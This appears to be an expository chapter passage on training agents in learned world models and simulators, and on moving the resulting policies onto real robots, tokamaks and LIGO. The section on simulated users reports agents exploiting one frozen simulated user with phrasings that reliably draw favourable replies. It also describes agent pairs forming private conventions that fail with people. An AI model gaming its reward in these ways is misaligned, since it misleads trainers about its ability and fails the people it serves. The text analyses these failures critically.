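A video world model can make errors that are easier to recognize once the images have been generated, such as a cup jumping from one place to another or an object moving before the gripper reaches it. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for such errors and used it to reduce the reward for a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions.

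To make training examples for the detector, the team gave the world model the actions from recorded runs and had it generate eight frames at a time. They compared these with the real frames on image content, depth, motion and picture quality, and combined the four measures into a score from 0 for the most faithful segments to 1 for the most hallucinated. The detector learned to estimate this score without the real frames, which do not exist during simulated practice.

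In training, the policy chooses eight actions, the world model generates the frames, and a separate network gives a reward R for progress on the task. The detector gives a score H, and the reward becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)·R.

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a reward of 1 falls to 0.85. With the same α, a completely hallucinated success still keeps 70% of its reward. The formula can't correct a false failure, since a reward of zero stays at zero. Because the learning algorithm compares each run with others in the same group, reducing all their rewards by the same proportion has no effect. The method therefore depends on some runs in a group being more reliable than others.

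Chen and colleagues tested the policies on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, after 200 training steps.

| Task set | Before practice | Practice without the detector | Practice with the detector (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Practice in the world model raised the average success rate by 15 points, but only about 3 of those points came from the detector. The detector helped most on the Spatial tasks and slightly reduced success on the Goal tasks, where hallucinations accumulated more. With the penalty set to α = 1, success on the Goal tasks rose to 66.2%, above the result without the detector. The best penalty therefore depends on the task, and finding it requires extra tests outside the world model.

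In tests that had a real G1 robot put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials. The policy without simulated practice succeeded in 27, and one trained with WoVR in 29. These results are encouraging, but a difference of three to five successes in 40 could easily be due to chance.

The detector performed well on a small test of 50 generated segments, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful segment, it ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time. Ranking by picture quality alone was correct 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp image did not indicate an accurate one. But the detector can learn only the errors that the four measures capture. A reaction with the wrong yield could look perfect on video, so a laboratory would need a detector based on chemical measurements.

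### When an ensemble is confidently wrong

Suppose the reactor's failure rate depends on the temperature of its cooling water, which no sensor records. The rate is 1% in winter and 2% in summer. If all 10,000 hours of records come from winter, every member of an ensemble will estimate a rate very close to 1%. Their disagreement will be almost zero, so the penalty will be too, and the agent will choose the wrong setting in summer. Adding members or training them from other random starting points would not help, because the records contain no data from summer.

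Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, produced this kind of failure in a simulated task where a robot pushed a T-shaped block and three networks predicted the result from camera images. When the researchers made the floor slippery partway through, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm based on disagreement would have gone off in 2% of the slippery runs and 5% of the normal ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

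The networks failed because they didn't use the block's earlier motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed the motion by replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by less than 3%. The image features did contain information about the floor, since a simple classifier could often use them to tell a slippery floor from a normal one. But in the training data the floor never changed and the block moved only when pushed. The current image and action were therefore almost enough to predict the next image, and all three networks learned to rely on them.

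This evidence comes from one task and three networks, which had far less training than the original version of the model. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that MOPO or MOReL fail, since both use measured quantities such as positions and speeds instead of image features. But their explanation is general. Disagreement between networks shows that an input is unfamiliar, while a change in the physics can leave the inputs looking familiar and alter only what follows. An ensemble of climate emulators trained on one historical record could fail in the same way, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature would rise together in every emulator's training data.

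Disagreement also becomes less informative as a simulated run gets longer. In normal conditions, its correlation with the block's position error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after fifteen. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that, over long runs in another common type of world model, disagreement stopped reflecting how far the simulation had strayed from reality, and the model overestimated rewards. A penalty that relies on disagreement would be weakest in long runs, so pessimism works better when runs are kept short.

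How well disagreement between networks tracks their error depends on the actions as well as the length of the run. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between five networks' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. An agent looking for an exploit tries unusual actions, for which disagreement is the least dependable sign of error.

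Elsewhere, disagreement has been a good guide to error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested it in a world model for robots and found that it still tracked error among runs of the same length, with a weakest correlation of 0.58. But as the title suggests, a signal can rank predictions correctly and still be the wrong size. A good ranking is therefore not enough for MOPO's guarantee, which requires u to be at least as large as the true error.

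An ensemble's better predictions do not necessarily make an agent safer. In a navigation test in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), agents that used an ensemble crashed in 36–40% of episodes, compared with 16–18% for agents that used another design, even though that design's prediction error was about 30% higher.

Comparing each prediction with what the real system then does gives a more direct warning. In Khan and Šiljak's test, the error in these one-step predictions rose to 2.08 times its normal level on the slippery floor. This check cannot protect an agent during simulated practice, because there is no real outcome to compare with, and on real equipment the warning comes only after the agent has acted. Khan and Šiljak recommend checking before training whether the model's inputs could reveal the change that the ensemble is supposed to detect. For the reactor, that would mean fitting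 a thermometer to the cooling water and collecting some records in summer.

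## Practice environments that change as the agent improves

Even in an accurate simulator, an agent stops learning once its tasks are too easy, and it may never start if they are too hard. Many researchers therefore let the practice environment change along with the agent, an approach they call *co-evolution*. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term strictly, requiring that at least two parts of a system keep adapting and that each influence how the other changes.

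A practice environment can change its tasks so that they stay useful, or change its simulator so that it predicts the real system better. Making the tasks harder does not correct a flask simulator that has the wrong energy barrier. Correcting it takes real measurements, which a later section covers.

### Why mixed results teach the most

In an *adaptive curriculum*, a generator proposes tasks, the agent attempts each one several times, and a program scores the attempts. The generator then uses the scores to make the next tasks harder, easier, or similar to the ones the agent failed.

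Suppose the flask agent has three tasks: to convert 50%, 80% or 99% of the starting material within a time limit and without overheating. It attempts each task eight times and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

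Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of three tasks, which require it to reach 50%, 80% and 99%. If it always reaches 50% and never reaches 99%, it learns nothing from those sixteen attempts, because every reward equals the average for its task. If it reaches 80% in half of its attempts, all of its learning comes from that task. Very hard tasks are wasteful even when they are possible, because at a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

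In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the variance of the rewards to choose which tasks to build on. For a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. But the variance can also be high because of luck rather than skill. If a faulty sensor marked flask runs as successes or failures at random, the task would look ideal.

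Another rule in Zong's survey favours tasks on which the agent does worse than a stronger reference agent. Both agents would score about 50% on the random task and zero on an impossible one, so the rule would select neither task. However, it requires a stronger agent.

### Adaptive against fixed difficulty

The most direct comparison comes from navigation. In *SimWorld Studio* (Kang, Ye and colleagues, May 2026), a language model writes code that builds city scenes in a 3D game engine. A second agent has to walk to a goal in these scenes, using camera images and readings of the goal's distance and direction.

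The routes have eight levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the goal is 4 to 8 metres away and almost straight ahead, with no obstacles. At the highest, it is 25 to 35 metres away and may be behind the agent, and obstacles take up 35% of the walkable area. The agent attempts 20 routes per round. The level rises when the agent's average success rate over the last five rounds reaches a threshold, which falls from 80% at the lowest level to 45% at the highest.

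The agent's network did not change. After each round, a language model wrote short rules based on the failures, such as turning around first if the goal is behind the agent, and added them to the agent's instructions.

After 25 rounds, Kang and colleagues tested the agent on 329 routes in separately built scenes. It reached the goal on 90% of them, compared with 72% for an agent that had practised only at a medium level and 50% for one with no practice. The 18-point gap is much too large to come from the choice of test routes. But they give one score for each condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

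It is less clear that the difficulty has to follow the agent's success. The adaptive agent practised at several levels and the other at only one, so variety alone might explain the gap. Practice at random levels would test this, because it provides the same variety without adaptation. The team lists such a condition but, in discussing the results, compares the adaptive agent only with the other two.

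During training, the success rate fell each time the difficulty rose, then recovered. An agent in an adaptive curriculum can therefore improve steadily while its training score stays flat, so its progress has to be measured on a fixed test.

### Repairing the environment or keeping better notes

Microsoft's *Echoverse* trains agents in working copies of web applications, such as email, banking and travel booking, each with its own database. A checker compares the database with the result the task requires. Between rounds, Microsoft sorts the failures. Some become training material for the agent, while others reveal faults in the application, the task or the checker, and automated tools then repair those faults.

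Some of these faults had made tasks impossible. In the travel application, a broken guest-count control stopped correct bookings from registering, and repairing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In a forum application, repairs and faster page loading raised the number of tasks solved in one set of 37 from 0 to 36. In a chat application, the checker no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded until a repair raised this to 99%. A curriculum that treated every failure as a sign of difficulty would have made the tasks easier and left the faults in place.

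As repairs improved the travel application, the success rate of the model trained on it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. Microsoft does not report a control run with the same amount of training on the unrepaired version. The repairs may also have made some test tasks possible for the first time, so the gain may not come from the model's learning alone.

Practice aimed at a particular weakness produced a more convincing result. The agents often got stuck on calendar controls, so Microsoft built an environment just for choosing dates. The success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.6% on the kinds of calendar used in training, and from 34.0% to 54.0% on ten kinds left out of training. The second gain shows that the agent had learned more than the layouts it practised on.

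Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGarten*, left the environment alone and changed the agents' notes. After each round, agents write a "playbook" of what they tried, what they saw and what to test next. The next round's agents start with no memory except the earlier playbooks. The team ran this procedure in four game-like worlds:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
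| Keep a dog engaged (score) | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Swap two cars across a one-lane bridge (seconds) | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Herd four sheep (score out of 100) | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Move rocks with a loader (score out of 100) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

All four results were better in the last round than in the first, but each figure comes from a single episode. The loader's scores show how much results can vary between episodes. Repeating the rounds with empty playbooks would show how much of the improvement came from the notes.

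Hide-and-seek is the exception. Each agent's opponent also keeps a playbook, so the practice gets harder without a task generator. With five games in each round, hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10. In a 2019 OpenAI study, agents that learned from scratch needed about 25 million episodes to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps. Chi and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison of efficiency, since their agents began with a language model's general knowledge of tools and space.

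### Practice written by a language model

DreamGym, Chen and colleagues' system, uses a language model both to simulate the environment and to write the tasks. The model receives the task, the history so far and similar cases from a store of past runs, then writes out its reasoning before producing the next state and the reward. It also writes variations on tasks whose rewards have high variance.

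The team trained this model on recorded runs before the agent began to practise. The store of runs and the list of tasks grow during practice. The new runs keep the practice suited to the agent's current ability, but because they are simulated, they cannot be used to detect the model's errors about a real website.

These are the success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO:

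| Practice | Online shopping | Household tasks | Websites (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

In shopping tasks, training in simulation worked nearly as well as training in the real environment, and adding a short period of real practice afterwards made the agent perform well above the level reached with real practice alone. The "real" environments for shopping and household tasks are also benchmark programs. Success on WebArena remained low. The paper's text reports a success rate above 30% for every agent trained only in DreamGym, but its results table lists rates of 9.1% to 14.5%.

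Without the task generator, success in shopping fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. This is evidence that new tasks help. As with SimWorld Studio, though, some of the benefit may come from variety.

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and retrains the world model too. The agent attempts tasks on live websites, and a language model picks out the runs it judges successful. The agent trains on these runs, while the world model learns from the collected runs to predict the next page. After two rounds, the world model simulates new attempts, each up to seven steps long, at the tasks the agent had failed. The successful attempts are added to the training data.

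The agent succeeded on 33.0% of 473 live-web tasks at first, and on between 38.2% and 38.7% after one, two and three rounds of training on its own runs. Adding the simulated attempts raised this to 42.5%. Simulated runs produced without a world model gave 39.0%, so the world model seems to have helped, though the difference is only about 17 tasks.

Retraining mostly improved the world model's first prediction. Between the first and second rounds, its quality score for the next page rose from 50.5 to 72.9 out of 100, but its score for the third page fell from 46.3 to 45.3. Most of a seven-step practice run therefore takes place on pages the model predicts poorly. Fang and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the agent is learning how to choose actions and invented pages add variety. Their argument is plausible for browsing but much less so for chemistry, as with Qwen-AgentWorld's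 invented worlds.

### Overfitting to one simulated partner

Many agents practise with a simulated user, a language model that plays a customer or colleague. An agent can learn that model's habits instead of how to deal with people. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with an almost deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied user, but it did worse in testing. The paper attributes this to the agent having found phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that one model.

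This problem is now called "simulator collapse". The term appears in the title of *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough: Simulator Collapse in Multi-Agent RL* (2026), which *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites. A "frozen" simulator does not change during training. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, also describe training that collapses when an agent overfits to a user with fixed behaviour, and they cite earlier work that trained the user along with the agent to prevent this.

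Two agents trained together can settle on private conventions that fail with people, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes. For example, they might come to treat a vague reply as agreement. Both would score well until a human customer gave a vague reply and meant no.

A frozen simulator can also work well if its behaviour is varied enough. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with a frozen copy did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other simulated users. This is good evidence that the agents did not overfit to one model, but the test users were all models rather than people.

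Cai's team lets a coding agent revise the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings during training. On the ColBench benchmark, this raised a small model's success score to 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the best earlier method. A more varied user alone accounts for very little of the gain. Mixing scripted replies with a language model's gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.20 without the scripted replies. The full method could also use up to five training runs, including restarts, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

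### Tasks that drift away from the real ones

A curriculum can drift toward tasks that nobody needs done. Each new task may differ only slightly from the last, but the differences add up, and success rates do not measure this drift. DreamGym limits the share of generated tasks in each round so that the agent keeps training on the original ones.

Echoverse shows that gains in a practice environment can transfer only partly to real websites. Training on the full set of applications raised the model's average score in Microsoft's own environments from 36.5% to 67.1%. On two benchmarks of live websites, scores rose only from 66.5% to 71.5% and from 40.5% to 43.4%. Microsoft attributes the difference to coverage, since its applications mostly involve private accounts and the benchmarks mostly involve public pages. More practice in the same applications did not help much either. In a harsher test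 where sites could block the agent, increasing the number of training runs from 6,400 to 20,000 changed the live benchmark scores from 54.8% to 55.6% and from 40.1% to 37.2%.

Training on simplified tasks can even make an agent worse. Microsoft trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on longer tasks whose early steps affected the later ones, then tested both on two live sites. On a recipe site, the short tasks lowered success from 80% to 75%, while the longer ones raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the short tasks left success at 48% and the longer ones raised it to 65%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so that gain is about six tasks and the size of the effect is uncertain.

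Task generators also need to reject impossible and trivial tasks. SimWorld Studio computes a walkable route to every goal before it accepts a task. Microsoft has an agent complete each task in the application, which proves that the task is possible but may exclude possible tasks that are too hard for that agent. Chi and colleagues also want automatic checks that a careless strategy fails and that a task teaches something useful in the next round, but they leave these to future work.

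### Applying this to a laboratory

None of these experiments trained an agent on a scientific task. SimWorld Studio tested navigation, AgentGarten used game-like worlds, and Echoverse and WebEvolver used web applications and websites. DreamGym covered shopping, household tasks and web pages, and the work on simulated users covered conversations and software tools. The arithmetic of mixed results should hold in a simulated laboratory too, because it depends only on the rewards.

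Checking that a task is possible is harder in simulated experiments. If an agent can complete a booking in a copy of a travel site, it can probably do so on the real site, but completing a reaction in a simulated flask proves only that the simulator's constants allow it. Suppose the task is to convert 80% of the starting material in ten minutes at no more than 370 K. The two flask simulators fitted the same measurements at 350 K, but they disagree on whether this task is possible. The one with the higher energy barrier converts 85% of the material, while the one with the lower barrier converts only 53%.

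An adaptive curriculum would tend to produce such tasks. Once the agent had mastered the reaction at 350 K, the generator would propose tasks that required faster results, and therefore higher temperatures, where nobody has taken measurements. The builder could restrict the generator to the measured range, but then the agent would never be prepared for anything hotter. A better option is to run every proposed task in several simulators that fit the data equally well. If the simulators give different results on whether the task is possible, the builder should set it aside until someone has run the real reaction at that temperature.

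## Moving the agent onto real equipment

Even a carefully tested simulator describes real equipment only approximately. The *transfer gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the real system. Engineers try to narrow it before the first trial by copying the hardware's delays and limits into the simulator and by varying whatever they cannot determine precisely. They then give the policy control in stages, so that any remaining gap appears while a conventional controller can still take over.

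### Matching the simulator to the hardware

A policy that works well in a simulator can be dangerous on real equipment if the simulator left out a delay. For example, the flask's deviation from its target temperature grows by 20% a minute, so x_new = 1.2x − u. In a simulator without delays, the best policy is u = 1.2x, which removes the whole deviation in one minute. If the real thermometer's reading arrives a minute late, the same policy sets the cooling from the previous minute's deviation, overshoots, and produces swings that grow by about 10% a minute. With the same delay, a gentler policy, u = 0.5x, produces swings that shrink by about 30% a minute. Training won't favor the gentler policy unless the simulator includes the delay.

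The simulator must also model the equipment between a command and its effect. In the magnetic controller that Subbotin and colleagues built for DIII-D, each command goes to a chopper, a switching device that sets the voltage on a coil. That voltage also depends on the coil's current and the power supply. The team took their model of the choppers from an existing DIII-D simulator. Staff sometimes rewire the coils between shots, usually to change the plasma's shape, and each policy works with only one wiring.

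Sensor errors can matter as much as problems with actuators. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested its simulator by running the machine's usual controller in it and comparing the results with two recorded shots. With a perfect sensor, the simulated plasma in one shot tended to swing widely or go out of control. After the team rescaled the position signal and added realistic noise, the simulated plasma oscillated within limits, much as the real plasma had. But the team fitted the scale factor to each shot separately, using 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other. The test therefore shows that the simulator can reproduce a known shot, but not that it can predict a new one.

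### Randomising what nobody knows exactly

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for uncertain parameters in each practice run, so the agent must find a policy that works across their whole range. Suppose the flask's contents must never exceed 370 K, the penalty for exceeding it is severe, and the thermometer may be wrong by an unknown amount. The agent's goal is to finish the reaction quickly, so it aims for a temperature as close to the limit as the range of thermometer errors in training allows. The results below assume an energy barrier of 75 kilojoules per mole.

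| Thermometer error in training | Reading the agent aims for | Time to convert 80% if the thermometer is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 K | 13 minutes |
| Up to 2 K either way | 368 K | 15 minutes |
| Up to 20 K either way | 350 K | 54 minutes |

If the real thermometer reads 1 K too low, the policy trained without errors heats the contents to 371 K and breaks the limit. Training with errors of up to 2 K prevents this but makes the reaction take two minutes longer. Training with errors of up to 20 K also prevents it, but the reaction takes more than three times as long because the policy is too cautious, allowing for large thermometer errors that may not occur in the laboratory.

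One remedy is to accept a small chance of crossing a limit. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) expected that guarding against every simulated case would make their plans too slow and conservative, so they applied a penalty only when the chance of crossing a limit exceeded 5%. If the flask's thermometer errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 K, guarding against 95% of them instead of 99.9% would reduce the margin from 15.5 K to 8.2 K. Whether a 5% chance is acceptable depends on the consequences of crossing the limit.

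Measurements are the best guide to the width of a range. Wang's team based some ranges on past control errors and their model's prediction errors, but chose others by judgement. Subbotin's team matched the simulated sensor noise to real signals. For the first session's controllers, they also varied the starting electron temperature at the plasma's centre between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts. Sonker and colleagues increased the noise in their policy's readings until its performance in simulation began to fall. Noise in the actions, as distinct from the readings, made the simulated EXL-50U policies fail sooner.

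Randomising the simulator with noise that averages zero prepares a policy for scattered readings, but not for a sensor that always reads high.

### Handing over control in stages

Before deployment, engineers freeze the policy so that it stops learning. They usually also remove the randomness that helped it explore. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for LIGO, whose detectors use lasers and mirrors to sense gravitational waves. The researchers replaced the policy's random action with its average. They then tested the policy against selected disturbances and altered machine settings, inspected the frequencies in its output, and converted it into code fast enough for the real control system.

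Researchers can also test a frozen policy by introducing deliberate faults in simulation. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, added a constant error to one reading, the plasma's stored energy, in an ITER-scale simulator. The policy adjusted the machine in response, which showed that it was using its sensors rather than replaying memorised settings. But a policy that steers a false reading to its target moves the true value off target, so this test cannot show that a policy is safe with a biased sensor. Choi and colleagues also changed the model of heat transport along with other plasma settings, and report that the policy kept robust control without retraining.

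Before the first real trial, the team should then write down what the simulator predicts, with a range for each quantity. It should also decide which period of the trial it will score and which results will count as failure. Otherwise, the team could easily look at the data afterwards and score only the period with the best results.

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the policy receives live readings and a computer logs its commands while the conventional controller still runs the machine. Engineers can check the log for reversed signs, wrong units, late calculations and commands beyond the hardware's limits. Like any open-loop test, shadow mode cannot show that the policy would keep the system stable.

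The policy then gets limited control, for example over one coil, for a short time, or within a narrow range of commands. On DIII-D, a separate fast loop that stabilises the plasma's vertical position kept running when the learned controller first took over. In the next shot, the team switched that loop off partway through, and control did not get worse. On EXL-50U, the learned policy acted only in a fixed time window, and the usual controller resumed afterwards.

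A fallback helps only if it takes over in time. If the flask's cooling system can lower the temperature by at most 2 °C a minute, no controller can recover from a deviation above 10 °C, because the deviation then grows faster than the cooling can reduce it. The fallback has to take over well before the deviation reaches 10 °C, to allow for delays and sensor errors.

### Steady errors in plasma rotation

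The rotation controller that Sonker and colleagues described in May 2026 shows how a policy can do well in simulation and still miss its targets on the machine. Every 20 milliseconds, it received an estimate of how fast the plasma was spinning at each depth, the target profiles for that moment and a fifth of a second later, and the current settings of the equipment. It controlled the gas valve, the microwave heating, and the power and torque of the neutral beams, which are streams of fast atoms that heat and push the plasma.

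The team trained the agent in simulation, using an ensemble of 25 networks fitted to past shots. Each simulated shot used one network, chosen at random, so the agent had to work on 25 slightly different versions of the machine. To avoid impossible targets, the team took each target profile from another shot in the same experimental session as the one being simulated.

In the one real shot, the policy took over after 1.5 seconds and adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards its target. At 3 seconds the target dropped. The policy made small changes, raising the beam power and reducing the torque, and let in much more gas, and the rotation fell. At 4.5 seconds the target changed to a profile close to the one the plasma already had, and the policy mostly held its settings. The rotation near the centre then jumped, and at about 5.2 seconds it moved back on its own. The team looked for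 two known kinds of instability and found no clear evidence of either. The steady offset from the targets persisted throughout.

Sonker and colleagues then simulated the experiment 30 times with the same pattern of targets. The policy tracked the targets noticeably better than in the real shot, and the equipment settings moved in broadly the same directions but by very different amounts. The team attributes these differences mainly to the mismatch between the smooth profiles used in training, from a program called Zipfit, and the noisy live estimates, from a neural network called RTCAKENN.

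This explanation is plausible, but one shot is not enough to rule out other causes. The simulator also had no actuator delays, and the microwave sources and beams had problems during the session. Shadow mode, or even a desk test, could have helped to separate the causes. The desk test would feed the frozen policy both kinds of estimate from the same past shot to show how much its commands depend on which kind it receives.

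The policy's design may have added to the offset, because it responded only to the current error, not to how long the error had lasted. Suppose a flask policy uses u = 0.7x, which should halve any deviation from the target every minute. If the real flask gains an extra 0.5 °C a minute that the simulator omits, the temperature settles 1 °C above the target, where the policy's cooling balances the extra heat. Conventional controllers avoid this with an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps increasing the correction until the offset disappears.

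### Converting training signals into live ones

Sonker and colleagues, from the same research group, addressed the sensor mismatch in November 2026. They first tried to train the world model on live estimates, but these were too noisy for it to learn well. They then kept the smooth profiles inside the simulator and trained a converter on about 5,000 shots that had both kinds of estimate. Given a smooth profile, the converter predicts the corresponding live estimate and how uncertain that prediction is. During practice, the policy receives the converted profiles, while the simulator still uses the smooth ones to compute the next state and the reward.

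The new policy also has a form of memory, a summary of recent events taken from a network that predicts the plasma's behaviour. This helps it distinguish plasmas that look alike at one moment but are about to behave differently. To prevent steady offsets, the team also added a penalty for accumulated error to the reward.

In simulation, the mismatch was costly. The scores below are total penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better.

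| Profile | Smooth readings | Live-style readings, no converter in training | Live-style readings, converter in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −299 | −1,032 | −405 |
| Electron temperature | −149 | −353 | −247 |

Training with the converter recovered about 85% of the loss for rotation and 52% for temperature. The rotation results support the explanation of the earlier offset, since changing the readings alone more than tripled the penalty. But they probably overstate the converter's value on the machine, because the test used the same converter as the training, so the policy had already practised with any mistakes in it.

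The group then ran one real shot for each profile and scored the first 2.5 seconds after the policy took over. The typical rotation error was 27.4 kilometres per second, or 20% of the average target. The electron temperature, which was already rising sharply when the policy took over, was off by 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, or 52% of the average target.

Steady offsets remained, with the rotation averaging 10.1 kilometres per second too high and the temperature 0.56 kiloelectronvolts too high. The squared offsets make up about 14% of the mean squared error in rotation and 60% in temperature. Only the policy trained with the converter ran on the machine, so the real shots do not show how much the converter helped.

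### Controlling the plasma's shape and height

Subbotin's magnetic controller avoids much of this problem because it doesn't use an estimated profile. DIII-D's usual shape controller relies on a program that reconstructs the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements. The learned policy uses the raw measurements, which a physics simulator can compute without reproducing the reconstruction program.

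Differences in heating still caused errors. One controller from the first session had trained on a reference shot in which the heating beams fired only in short bursts. It held the shape of a plasma under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared when the beams were switched off. In another shot, where the plasma's edge moved towards the wall, the policy had produced 15% less total coil current than the reference while the plasma's pressure was higher.

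For the second session, the team reports error statistics from 11 shots. The plasma's centre was usually within about 0.25 cm of its target horizontally and 0.5 cm vertically. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally, compared with the 4 cm error in its height. The errors clustered around particular values, which the team takes as a sign that the simulator limited precision more than random variation did. The figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's activity, so they describe settled control well but leave out the moments just after takeover, when a fallback may matter most.

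EXL-50U needed better control of the plasma's height. In a run of 251 shots, 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions. The new policy reads the plasma's height and sets the voltage of one control coil. It trained for 100,000 steps on a simulator reconstructed from a single shot. When Xing and colleagues tested the policy in a simulation of a different shot, its time-weighted error was about twice the conventional controller's, but the policy used about a third less voltage. Adding an integral term cut the error to less than half the conventional controller's.

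On the real machine, the learned policy kept the plasma's height stable while it was in control in more than ten shots. For seven of these shots, Xing and colleagues compared the conventional controller's last 100 milliseconds with the policy's first 100. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. But the conventional controller always ran first, so changes in the plasma over those 200 milliseconds could explain some of the difference in voltage. Running the policy first in half the shots would show whether they do.

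In one of the shots, the plasma stayed close to the midplane for the first 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to fall, and over the next 100 milliseconds the plasma drifted away and its oscillations grew, although the policy had not changed. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the simulator and the changing plasma, and expect the policy will need to adapt during a shot or be designed for a wider range of conditions.

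### Predictions made before the shot

Wang and colleagues worked on the rampdown, the end of a shot, when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. A disruption does less damage once both are low, but reducing them too quickly can itself cause one. Their agent produced a timetable in advance for the current, the beam heating and the plasma's shape, and TCV's ordinary control system carried it out. This is a cautious way to use a learned policy, because people can inspect the whole plan before the shot.

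The simulator combined simple physics equations with neural networks. It learned from 311 past rampdowns, only five of them close to the high-performance plasmas the team cared about, and could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns a second. The team aimed to bring the plasma down to 40 kiloamperes of current and 0.5 kilojoules of energy without a disruption. Two earlier shots with an unoptimised plan had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules.

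The experiment took nine shots, two of which were used to fix an old software fault. In the next shot, the plasma moved slightly away from its planned distance to the inner wall. This made its vertical instability grow about ten times as fast, and the shot ended in a disruption. The team then added errors in this distance to the randomised training. A later shot had similar errors without the surge in instability, even though its plasma was more elongated, which normally makes it less stable. This is good evidence for randomising an error that the hardware makes, though it comes from comparing two shots.

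For the last four shots, the team recorded its predictions in advance. Two shots started at the usual current of 140 kiloamperes and two at 170, a level from which the training data contained no rampdowns. In all four, the current fell below the 40-kiloampere goal. In one of the 170-kiloampere shots, the measurements fell largely within the predicted ranges, and the forecasts of energy and density were accurate. The other strayed further from its predictions because a heating beam lost power and an instability appeared that the simulator did not include. It still ended safely, so the plan had some margin for unmodelled events.

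Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in the energy remaining at the end of the shots. The fall in current was significant only when they excluded the two shots spent on the software fault. They urge caution about both results because the comparison group had five shots and the condition of the machine's walls changes over time. They add that the plans were simple enough that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. The fast simulator may therefore have contributed more to the results than the learning algorithm did.

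### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

LIGO's mirrors have to stay aligned while the ground shakes and powerful laser light pushes on them. A controller that corrects them strongly also passes sensor noise to the mirrors, which can hide gravitational waves between 10 and 30 hertz. Buchli and colleagues trained a policy for the hardest of LIGO's alignment control loops, at the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana.

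Their simulator was a simple linear model fitted to measurements of the real instrument. For each practice run, they varied the frequency of the mirrors' instability and the strength and pattern of the ground motion. Filters split the simulated signal into frequency bands, and each band received a score between 0 and 1 for good alignment or low noise. The reward was the product of these scores, so it was high only when every score was high. The team had first tried the method on part of a smaller prototype at Caltech.

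On 5 December 2024, the policy had sole control of its loop, and the team analysed more than ten minutes of that period. Compared with the standard controller, the policy reduced control noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that range. Including sessions in April and August, it ran on the instrument for well over an hour. Above 0.1 hertz, the simulation matched the real system well. It was known to be inaccurate at lower frequencies because it left out how the real system passes slow corrections to other parts of the suspension.

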